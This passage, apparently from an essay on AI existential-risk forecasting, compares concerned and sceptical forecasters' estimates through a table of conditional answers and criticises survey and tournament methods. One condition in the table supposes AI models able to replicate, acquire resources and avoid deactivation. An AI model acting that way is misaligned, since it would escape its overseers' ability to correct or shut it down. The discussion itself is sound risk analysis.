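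The Institute's panel has drawn similar criticism. In 2025 the Institute offered members three scenarios for AI in 2030, and even the slowest had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours. A co-author of the report, speaking personally, replied that members only had to choose the closest match. The Institute had also asked members what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, but it described the answers as probabilities until it corrected this in December 2025. A member who is barely confident that 30 percent will choose "slow" and one who is certain of it would both answer 30 percent.

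A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters wait so long to learn whether they were right and good short-term substitutes for the long-term questions are hard to find. Most evidence that people can forecast at all comes from political questions that are resolved within two years.

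### How much of the gap is about capability

The conditional answers from the adversarial collaboration allow a rough calculation. The table starts from each group's initial median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| What participants assume | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what they knew in 2023 | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 | 250 |
| By 2030, testers don't find that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 22.8% | 0.1% | 22.7 | 228 |
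| Testers do find this | 25% | 1% | 24 | 25 |
| By 2030, yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 10% | 0.05% | 9.95 | 200 |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 26% | 0.5% | 25.5 | 52 |

If AI turned out less capable by 2030 than the concerned group feared, their estimate would fall by about 2 points, or 9 percent of the gap. The earlier figure of 5 percent is lower mainly because it also includes the chance that the testers find the abilities.

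Of these events, a collapse in investment is the closest to everyone deciding that AI was hype. It would cut the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe by 60 percent and the sceptics' by half. The gap in percentage points would also shrink by 60 percent, but only because the concerned group's estimate starts much higher. The concerned group would still think catastrophe 200 times as likely as the sceptics do. Both groups gave these answers in ten minutes and thought a collapse unlikely. Investment could also collapse for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a war.

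If testers like METR found that AI is more capable than the sceptics think, the sceptics' estimates of AI risk would rise tenfold. That is the largest convergence in the table, measured as a ratio, but the groups' estimates would still differ by a factor of 25.

A large enough capability discount could explain much more of the gap. A concerned forecaster who accepted the sceptics' date of 2450 would have little reason to fear extinction by 2100. But the sceptics still expect powerful AI to arrive this century. They reached 2450 because they doubt that robots will improve quickly and that people will use powerful AI widely. Exaggerated claims about current models are not evidence for a delay of four centuries.
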